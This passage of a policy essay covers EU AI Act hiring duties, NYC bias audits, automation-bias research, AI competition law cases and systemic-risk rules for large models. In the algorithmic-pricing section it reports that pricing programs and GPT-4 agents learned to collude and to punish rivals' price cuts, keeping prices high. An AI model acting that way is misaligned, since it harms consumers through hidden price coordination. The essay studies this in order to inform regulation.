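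Older systems get a further concession. If the Lyon company sells a single copy of its program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) This gives companies a reason to release early and then leave the design alone, even when a change would reduce bias. Most software needs regular updates, so the exemption may not last long, but regulators will have to decide which updates are significant.

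Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only postponed the problem. Someone worried about biased hiring could object for the opposite reason, since applicants must wait another 16 months for protection. A delay made sense while companies had no standards to follow. But only one standard has been published, and the delay will have achieved little if companies are in the same position at the end of 2027.

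### What happened in New York

New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, imposes a narrower version of these duties. An independent auditor must have done the bias audit within the past year. The employer must notify applicants and publish a summary comparing how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group. It does not have to stop using software that does badly. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one.

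Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, as a job applicant might. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. Fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit.

An outsider cannot tell whether the other 373 employers broke the law. The city's rules cover an employer if it relies on the software's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human judgment. Each employer decides privately whether it meets this test. A missing audit may therefore mean that the employer uses no such software, considers itself exempt, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance". An employer with a bad result also has good reason not to publish it, because rejected applicants could use it in a discrimination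 claim that would cost far more than the fine.

The state comptroller's 2025 audit, which found many more possible violations than the city had, also tested the complaints system. When auditors called the city's helpline about hiring software, three quarters of their calls never reached the responsible agency.

The AI Act avoids some of these weaknesses. The Lyon company's program is high-risk mainly because of what the company sells it for, so a recruiter who plays down its influence does not change the classification. The fines are large enough to matter. But EU regulators will also depend on companies to classify their own systems honestly, and lawmakers gave the delay in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the duties.

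Outside testing has a better record when the testers name the companies. A 2018 study found that facial analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ often misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three companies' products and found that their error rates for these women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's software, which the earlier study had not covered, misclassified the gender of 31 percent of them. The comparison covers only a few companies, but it suggests that publicity made a difference. Testing a model alone still has limits, since a lower error rate does not establish whether an employer or a police force should use the software.

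### Do human overseers catch mistakes?

Researchers have tested this directly in hiring. Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and Caliskan (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Participants who had no recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time. These were online volunteers making imaginary hires, so professional recruiters might do better.

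Experience does seem to help people catch an AI system's errors, though not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to grade, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced did so 82 and 46 percent of the time.

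A better AI system can make human oversight worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 CVs with AI systems of different quality. The recruiters with the better system put in less effort and were less accurate than those with the worse one. A provider that improves its AI system, as Article 9 requires, may therefore weaken the human check that Article 14 relies on.

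The most encouraging evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Because of a technical fault, the county's software sometimes displayed the wrong risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong. They didn't know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, so they had some basis for disagreeing, much more than a recruiter who sees only a ranked list.

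Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, a person working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better at the task than the AI system to begin with. That is a discouraging result for laws on human oversight, because employers mostly buy software for tasks that they think it does better or faster than their staff. (The argument from dignity for keeping a person involved does not depend on accuracy.)

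The AI Act does less about automation bias than these results justify. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, although awareness alone may not change what people do. They also think the law focuses too much on providers, when the workplace also contributes to the bias. For example, a recruiter who has to clear 400 applications by Friday will rely on an AI system's ranking whatever the manual recommends. Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to draw on research into how people use AI systems, and to hold both providers and deployers responsible.

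Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies. He would require a public agency to show that its human oversight works before adopting the software. Employers could adapt this idea cheaply by planting wrong scores among the real ones during a trial. If recruiters caught only 20 of 100 planted scores, the employer would know that their review could not justify using an unreliable program.

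### Providers that certify themselves

The objection to self-certification is that the Lyon company profits from selling its program and also decides whether it is ready for sale. Among the uses on the Act's sensitive list, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an independent assessor (called a notified body). Once harmonised standards exist, makers of these systems who follow them in full can choose to assess themselves instead, so the standards may reduce outside checks.

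Independent assessors can also fail. For years the German certification company TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. An assessor paid by the manufacturer may not look very hard, and one that checks only documents can miss a fraud. There would also be too few qualified assessors to check every hiring program in Europe.

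The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other listed uses without new legislation, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough assessors. It will need evidence of how well self-assessment works, and national authorities could supply some by testing a random sample of self-certified programs every year. This would also give providers a reason to be honest.

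### A risk "judged to be acceptable"

Article 9 requires the provider to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", but it specifies neither a threshold nor who should make that judgment. Suppose the Lyon program passes 300 out of 1,000 men. One provider might tolerate a pass rate for equally qualified women that is 80 percent of the men's, or 240 out of 1,000. A stricter one might insist on 95 percent, or 285. The choice affects 45 women in every thousand, and both providers could claim to have followed Article 9.

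The best defence of this vagueness is that no single threshold could suit both a hiring program and a system that controls a water supply. Providers must also set their own thresholds before they test, so at least they cannot change them after seeing the results. Standards could narrow the range for each kind of system, and *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* adds that further guidance will be needed as the technology changes.

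But a committee of engineers would then decide how much inequality the law permits. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry involvement in writing standards could weaken them. Requiring providers to publish their thresholds with a short justification would be a modest improvement, because applicants, trade unions and rival companies could then at least argue about them.

### Agents that change their tasks

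The AI Act's drafters were thinking of a product that a company finishes, assesses and sells. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the drafters tacitly assumed a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a clear role. These assumptions fit the Lyon program quite well but fit an agent badly.

Suppose the hospital buys a general office agent to schedule interviews, and a manager tells it to deal with the nursing vacancies. The agent looks up the applicants online, ranks them and writes the rejections. It is now doing high-risk work that nobody assessed it for, and the manager may not realise this.

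The Act partly addresses this by transferring the provider's duties to a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The hospital would then be responsible for a risk management system, a technical file and a conformity assessment for software it did not build. The original provider must help by sharing information and giving technical access. The 2026 amendments spelled out this duty in more detail and added fines for breaking it. However, the provider is excused from this duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A provider could put that in its terms of use and leave the hospital with duties it cannot perform.

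Another rule covers systems that keep learning after release. If the provider describes the expected changes in advance and the system stays within them, it does not need a new assessment. This would work for a ranking program that adjusts its weights every month, but it would be nearly impossible to write a useful list of expected changes for an agent that accepts any instruction in plain English.

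A better approach would be to limit what the agent can do. The provider could block it from ranking or rejecting applicants until somebody has assessed it for recruitment, and could record its actions so that the hospital and the authorities can see when it takes on a new kind of task. Such blocks will sometimes fail, because a request to "summarise the strongest candidates" also requires the agent to rank applicants. Regulators would therefore have to monitor agents in use as well as inspect them before release. That takes more technical staff than most regulators have, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments can easily provide the expertise.

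## Competition law and concentrated AI markets

Competition law covers overcharging customers and shutting out rivals, which a company can do even while fulfilling every duty on design, testing and human oversight. These problems come up often in AI because a few companies control much of what everyone else needs: chips, data centres, the most capable models, and the apps and search engines people use to reach those models.

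### Three tools and what each must prove

Cartel law forbids agreements between competitors that restrict competition. The main provisions are section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. An authority has to prove that separate companies agreed, or at least knowingly coordinated. It usually doesn't have to prove an effect on the market if the companies fixed prices or divided up customers, but it does for less obviously harmful agreements, such as a joint research project.

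The law on dominance applies to a company acting alone, and it does not prohibit being big. In the United States, the plaintiff must show that the company has monopoly power and won or kept it by excluding rivals, not just by having a better product. In the EU, the Commission must show that the company has a dominant position and has abused it, for example by refusing rivals access to something they need.

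Merger authorities have to predict whether a deal would substantially reduce competition, and they can then try to block it or demand changes. But companies usually have to report a deal only if it counts as a merger and exceeds a size threshold, and many AI deals do not meet both conditions.

### Deals that escape merger review

Nvidia sells most of the chips on which companies train and run large models. When it tried to buy the chip designer Arm, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued, and Nvidia gave up in 2022. In December 2025, in a deal reported to be worth $20 billion, Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a start-up that designs rival chips, and hired its founder and other senior staff. Groq remained a separate company.

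American law requires companies to report large purchases of shares or assets and wait before completing them. An exclusive licence can count as an asset, but a non-exclusive one generally does not, and neither does hiring people. The authorities may still challenge a deal that nobody had to report, but by then the engineers have changed employers and a court is unlikely to order them to return.

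Europe has a different gap, because the EU's main merger threshold requires at least two of the companies to have EU sales of more than €250 million each, and an AI start-up may have almost no sales. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, and paid it about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. The Commission thought this amounted to a merger but couldn't review it because Inflection was too small. Seven member states asked the Commission to review the deal anyway, but withdrew their requests after the EU Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a cancer-testing company, that states cannot refer deals they have no power to review themselves. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which has more flexible rules, reviewed the deal and cleared it.

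Partnerships are harder to classify because the developer stays formally independent. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. After 15 months, the CMA concluded in March 2025 that the partnership was not a merger it could review. It found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not gone on to control it. The CMA also found that it had no power to review Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic.

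An FTC staff report in January 2025 described what cloud companies get for investing in AI developers, including a share of revenue and a promise that the developer will spend much of the money on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that developers might find it costly to change cloud provider, and that investors might learn a competitor's secrets. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic would have struggled to raise as much money elsewhere, and without these two companies Google would have had fewer serious rivals.

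Competition authorities have also investigated cloud computing. In July 2025 an inquiry by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 percent of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that customers rarely switch. It recommended that the CMA consider using its newer powers to set rules for both companies. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into both under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on very large platforms without requiring proof of abuse.

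### Access to WhatsApp

A developer with a good model still has to reach users. In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to bar other companies from offering general-purpose AI assistants there, leaving only Meta's own. After the European Commission began investigating, Meta offered to let rivals back in for a fee. The Commission considered the fee too high for competitors to survive on the platform.

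On 9 June 2026, the EU ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp while the investigation continues. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports that the order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and that Meta risks fines of up to 10 percent of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal. According to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026), this was the first such interim order since 2019.

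To issue an interim order, the Commission need only make a preliminary finding of infringement and show an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. Meta argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that their chatbots strained its systems, and that it had restored their access for a fee. The Commission rejected all three arguments in its full decision, published in October (MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

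Lianos defends this kind of early action in *Synthetic futures and competition law*. Once a digital market has tipped towards one company, an authority may be unable to reverse the damage, so he would accept more mistaken interventions in exchange for fewer missed ones. Meta's best objection is that the order gives OpenAI and others free use, possibly for three years, of a service that ordinary European businesses pay for, before any final decision that Meta broke the law. The Commission could have set a moderate fee instead, but it would then have had to work out a fair amount.

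### The AI terms of the Google search case

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, largely by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. By the time he chose remedies in September 2025, many people were putting their questions to chatbots. Mehta saw AI companies as the first serious challenge to Google in years, so he was reluctant to order a drastic remedy such as the sale of its Chrome browser. He also wanted the remedies to stop Google from doing in AI what it had done in search.

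The judgment therefore covers Google's Gemini app as well as its search engine. Google may not make exclusive distribution deals for either, or require phone makers to carry one product to get another. It may still pay to be the default, but Mehta later limited such deals to one year. Google must also share parts of its search index and some data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. Sharing what people searched for raises privacy questions. The judgment's terms last six years.

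Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly ruling. Both asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), and they are also disputing in Mehta's court how to carry out the existing order.

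Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, thinks the courts have been far too lenient. In September 2026 another judge, Leonie Brinkema, declined to break up Google's advertising technology business, although she had found an illegal monopoly there. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. He has a fair point about deterrence, since Google has kept the businesses it used to break the law. But the order to share data might give AI companies search data, which a forced sale of Chrome would not have done.

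Regulators elsewhere have focused on the AI answers that Google puts above its search results. In December 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Google uses publishers' content for these answers on unfair terms. In January 2026 the CMA proposed that publishers be able to keep their content out of the answers without disappearing from ordinary search results.

### How programs learn to keep prices high

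All these cases concern a company that shuts out others, but AI may also weaken competition when no company is shut out. If two sellers each leave pricing to a program, the programs may learn that undercutting each other is unprofitable. Customers then pay close to a monopoly price, even though the sellers never agreed on prices. Economists call this tacit collusion.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed how it can happen. They simulated a market with two sellers whose prices were set by Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table. A row stands for a situation, meaning the prices that both sellers charged last time, and a column for a price the program could charge now. Each cell holds an estimate, *Q*, of the present and future profit from charging that price in that situation.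 After every round the program updates one cell:

new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × best *Q* in the next situation)

Here *α* is the weight given to the latest experience and *δ* is the weight given to the future. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 cells. The programs choose prices at random at first, then increasingly pick the price with the highest *Q*. They start with no information about the market and cannot communicate.

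Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and scored profits on a scale from 0 percent (the competitive level) to 100 percent (the level of a perfect cartel). The programs typically reached 70 to 90 percent. In this market a perfect cartel earns about 50 percent more than two competing firms, so a score of 80 percent means profits roughly 40 percent above the competitive level.

High prices alone would not prove collusion, because badly designed programs might fail to learn that they could earn more by charging less. So Calvano and colleagues tested what happened when one seller cut its price. The other program cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to the old level, which showed that the programs had learned to punish undercutting. When the researchers lowered *δ* from 0.95 to 0.35, so that the programs gave less weight to future profits, the score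 fell to 16 percent, as expected if the threat of later punishment was keeping prices up.

The experiment's main weakness is how long the programs took to learn. At one typical setting, they needed 850,000 rounds on average before their behavior stabilized, which would take 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that more advanced programs sometimes learn to collude much faster. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of this research, found little evidence that companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices. It also describes a study in which collusion broke down when the programs moved to a different market from the one they had trained in.

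### What happened at German petrol stations

Germany requires petrol stations to report every price change, which makes it a good place to look for the effect outside a simulation. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but stations did not announce that they had bought it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from the stations' pricing. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, most of them around the middle of 2017.

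A station might have bought the software because its business was changing anyway. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how many stations of the same brand had adopted, on the theory that head offices had encouraged adoption. Adoption raised profit margins by about 15 percent on average, according to a summary by two of the researchers (Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*). In places with only two or three stations, margins were almost 40 percent higher where all had adopted than where none had.

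The variation in the effect across markets is more informative than the average. Stations without local competitors gained nothing from the software, and in places with two or three stations, margins did not rise if only some adopted it. Software that only predicted demand better should have helped those stations too. After every station in a local market had adopted the software, stations also matched rivals' price cuts faster, much like the programs in the simulations.

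If a station normally earns a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 40 percent increase in that margin adds about €1.60 to the price of a 50-litre tank. No driver would sue over that amount, even if there were a clear defendant. It is still unclear exactly how the software raised margins. One company's product was widely adopted in Germany (Harrington 2024), so some stations may have used the same program as a nearby competitor, but the researchers could not see which software each station had.

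### Language models as price setters

A company can use a language model to set prices without first training it for 850,000 rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in almost the same market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each copy set prices for one seller, saw the prices and its own results from the last 100 rounds, and could leave notes for itself. The agents' instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and they could communicate only through prices.

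The researchers ran 21 markets of 300 rounds with each of two sets of instructions. Prices ended well above the competitive level with both. With instructions that repeated the importance of profit, total profits came close to those of a monopoly. Prices were lower with instructions that included the point that a lower price usually sells more. To find out what caused these prices, the researchers went back to early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged more. The main result also held for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

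Later experiments suggest that such collusion is easy to start but may be fragile. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that prices rose 22 percent with two agents and 36 percent with three, but only 3 percent with five. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program prevented lasting coordination. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna, agents settled into collusion in three of five markets. When the researchers replaced one seller's agent with a fresh one, coordination mostly broke down, but prices rose because the new agent began above even the monopoly price. Changing a company's pricing agent may therefore not restore competition.

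The risk of collusion also depends on whether sellers choose to use pricing algorithms. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025), participants in a laboratory market could use an algorithm trained by simulation. Depending on the conditions, between 45 and 86 percent did, but there was only limited evidence that this increased collusion. The risk is probably greatest in markets with two or three sellers who all automate their pricing, as the petrol study also suggests.

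### The missing agreement

A cartel authority that discovered two such programs would need evidence beyond parallel prices that points to an agreement, such as a meeting, a message or an exchange of confidential plans. American and EU law both allow companies to watch each other's prices and respond. Two petrol stations on the same road, for example, can lawfully keep their prices high for years because each knows that the other would match any cut.

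This rule exists partly because nobody has found a sensible alternative for human sellers. Although a court can order two managers to stop meeting, it cannot easily order a manager to ignore a competitor's posted prices.

Programs may allow other approaches, such as making companies liable if they knew, or should have known, that their AI system would facilitate collusion, which Kuenzler (2025) considers in *Personalized Competition Law*. There is some precedent in the EU. The operator of an online booking system had told travel agencies that it would cap their discounts, and in 2016 the Court of Justice held that agencies which knew of the message and did not object could be presumed to have colluded. However, that ruling relied on a message, and tacit collusion can occur without one. Liability for high prices alone would catch more tacit collusion, but courts would have to distinguish it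 from prices rising together because of higher costs or demand.

Clark and Ershov suggest testing pricing programs in simulated markets before companies use them. An authority could cut a simulated rival's price and see whether the program retaliates. Such a test is impossible with a human manager, and it would give companies a rule they could follow. Language models are harder to test because a few words in the instructions can change the result, and companies can rewrite the instructions at any time. Requiring companies to keep their instructions and the agents' notes would help. Fish and colleagues report that in 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the US Justice Department, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance". He is right about compliance programmes, but they do not resolve cases in which the companies never made an agreement.

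### RealPage and California's AB 325

An agreement between competitors is easier to prove when they give their data to the same company. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and it based those recommendations on combined confidential data that many of them supplied about their leases and vacancies. Plaintiffs call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with RealPage as the hub and the landlords as the spokes. White House economists estimated in December 2024 that such software had cost American renters about $3.8 billion in 2023.

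The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and settled in November 2025. Under the settlement, RealPage's software may not use competitors' confidential data to calculate rents, and the company may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old. RealPage also agreed to change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents and to accept a monitor, but it paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing.

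A federal court approved a settlement of nearly $360 million in the renters' own class action (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). That is less than a tenth of the economists' estimate for a single year. Several states are continuing with their own claims and deny that the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage made them pointless (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). One landlord, LivCor, agreed in June 2026 to pay nine states $7 million in penalties. A judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date for the District of Columbia's case.

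These cases depended on the pooled data. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that hotels in Las Vegas had not restrained trade merely by licensing the same pricing software. Nobody alleged that the software shared the hotels' confidential information, and each hotel could ignore its recommendations.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, goes a little further than federal law. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitors' data, public or not, to influence prices. It bans using or supplying one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, which was probably illegal already. It also bans coercing anyone to adopt a price the algorithm recommends. Its most useful change may be to what a complaint must contain. In federal court, a plaintiff who describes only parallel prices loses before seeing the company's documents.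 Under AB 325, a complaint must make an agreement plausible, but it need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

Neither the RealPage settlement nor California's AB 325 applies to the German petrol stations if each bought its own software and freely decided to follow it. Even if the stations used the same software, AB 325 would require an agreement or coercion. Both measures deal well with landlords who pool confidential data, but they leave tacit collusion by independent programs legal.

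### When rivals want to slow down together

An agreement among AI companies might also protect the public. For example, three frontier developers might agree not to release any model above a certain capability until all of them have finished the same safety tests. Competition lawyers would see this as an agreement among rivals to withhold a product.

If AI developers agreed to wait for safety reasons, American courts would either condemn the agreement outright or weigh its effects under the "rule of reason", which is more likely for a new kind of safety agreement. Even under the rule of reason, the developers would have trouble defending it. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this because defendants may argue that a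 restriction promotes competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. Developers who argued that they must all wait because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument. Anyone who proved an illegal agreement and a resulting loss could claim three times the damage.

EU law gives the developers more room. Under Article 101(3), a restrictive agreement is lawful if the companies prove four things:

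- It improves products or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- The restriction goes no further than necessary.
- It does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

A shared set of tests could meet all four conditions. A pause by every leading developer might fail the last condition, because customers could not get a better model elsewhere. The Court of Justice has sometimes accepted restrictions that serve another public interest, such as professional ethics, but it ruled in 2023 that this reasoning does not apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition.

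Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious when companies agree on a shared safety standard. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Their engineers had held legitimate technical meetings for years. A shared safety standard can limit competition in the same way if companies promise each other to do no more than it requires.

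Rivals have several safer ways to cooperate. Under the Commission's guidelines, voluntary standards are generally acceptable if they are written openly, anyone can take part, and anyone can use them on fair terms. In the United States, companies can ask the Justice Department for a letter stating whether it intends to sue, and those that register a joint research venture face only actual damages rather than triple damages. Under the Defense Production Act, the President can sponsor voluntary agreements that give participants a defence to antitrust claims. Rivals may also lobby together for a law requiring them all to pause.

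The competition-law risk of a pause in AI development depends heavily on how developers organise it. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers stop work when a model shows dangerous capabilities in testing, and describes several versions of the scheme. If each company pauses on its own, under public pressure, there is no agreement between them to challenge. If the companies promise each other to pause, that promise is an agreement that regulators could challenge. If a statute requires the pause, competition law is no longer much of an obstacle, but this version depends on a legislature passing the statute.

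Supporters of a safe harbour for safety coordination want to remove legal uncertainty, because a company's lawyers may veto even harmless cooperation when the penalties are so high. In 2023 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination antitrust law permits. Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021) had examined the tension between such coordination and EU competition law, and argued that careful design could resolve much of it. Opponents of a safe harbour fear that the largest developers would write a release standard that only they could afford to meet and present it as a safety measure.

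A narrow exemption would answer much of this objection. It could let developers share test methods, dangerous findings and reports of security incidents, provided smaller developers can take part and nobody discusses prices or customers. Competition law probably allows most of this already, so the exemption would mainly reduce legal uncertainty. An agreement to delay releases is more restrictive and easier to abuse, so a public authority should have to approve the reason for the delay and its length.

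### More rivals and a faster race

Even perfect enforcement of competition law would leave a problem of existential risk. With more developers, society depends less on any one company's judgment, and customers can leave a careless supplier, but more companies might release something dangerous. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back a dangerous model, two developers will both hold back 81 percent of the time, and five will all hold back 59 percent of the time.

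Competition may also make AI companies less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models teams that can gain speed by skimping on safety, where the winner's carelessness determines the chance of disaster. More teams, or greater hostility between them, could increase the danger. The model assumes that one team wins everything, which exaggerates the pressure in a market where several companies can make money at once. It also leaves out the benefits of rivalry, such as independent researchers finding faults in each other's AI systems.

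Competition authorities cannot do much about this trade-off. Their statutes direct them to consider prices, quality, choice and innovation, and releasing a more capable model sooner normally counts as a benefit. A court could split a frontier developer that had broken the law into two companies, but both would probably start with the same model and compete to release the next one first. Another regulator would have to assess whether the new model was safe to release.

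## Systemic-risk duties for large models and platforms in the EU

In the European Union, that job belongs to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access to the most capable models, fine their developers, and have a model taken off the market, although developers do not need its permission to release one. These powers depend on the AI Act's concept of systemic risk. The Act imposes systemic-risk duties on a developer because its model is very capable. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, also uses the phrase, but it imposes such duties on a platform because very many people use it.

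### Which models the AI Act covers

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) divides the AI Act's definition of systemic risk into three parts. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer through the companies that build products on the model to their customers.

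The word "specific" is hard to apply because older models can also assist cyberattacks or discriminate against job applicants. On a strict reading, hardly any type of risk would be specific to the newest models. Hacker and colleagues conclude, somewhat reluctantly, that a risk qualifies if the most advanced models make it significantly worse. Under this test, a model that gives a would-be bioterrorist much better help than its predecessors did would pose a systemic risk, but one that is only as biased as its predecessors would not, however many people the bias affects.

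Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses computation as a proxy. Under European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A common estimate for a language model is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters it needs 1.08 × 10^25, just over.

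Under the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission considers factors such as the model's benchmark results and how many businesses use it. A developer can ask for a designation to be reassessed after six months.

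Article 55 gives the developer of such a model four duties:

- It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development.
- It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- It must protect the model, and the machines that hold it, against attack.

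Developers who give their models away under an open-source licence escape some of the Act's other duties, but not these.

### Two kinds of error in a computation threshold

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training computation misses some dangerous models. Suppose that better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. A capability that takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP now would take 10^25 next year and 5 × 10^24 the year after, when a developer could reach it without notifying anyone. Newer models also gain a good deal from extra computation used while answering a question, and the threshold doesn't count that computation.

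Harm also depends on where people use a model. Hacker and colleagues worry about smaller systems built deep into critical infrastructure, and note that image models far from the frontier have produced sexual deepfakes of real people.

The rule for modified models has a similar gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that alters somebody else's model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Removing the safeguards from a model that anyone can download takes a tiny fraction of that computation.

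The threshold also covers models that no longer deserve special attention. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was among the best available in 2024 but far behind by 2026. The threshold would also cover a huge model that only a few researchers use.

Hacker and colleagues describe a related "moving target problem". Because the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, an older model can lose its systemic-risk status as more capable models appear, even if just as many companies rely on it and it is just as dangerous. This may matter less in practice than they suggest. The computation used to train a model never falls, so the presumption stays in place until the developer persuades the Commission to drop it.

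Still, a count of operations is useful because a developer knows it before training begins and it is harder to manipulate than a test score. It works reasonably well as a reason for the AI Office to look at a model, and the Act mostly uses it that way. The Commission can exempt models above the threshold or designate models below it, and must update the threshold when technology requires it. The power to designate smaller models is the weak point, because the Commission first has to find out that a small model is dangerous.

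### The Code of Practice

Article 55 tells a developer to evaluate and reduce risks, but not which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of this. Its safety and security chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
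- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

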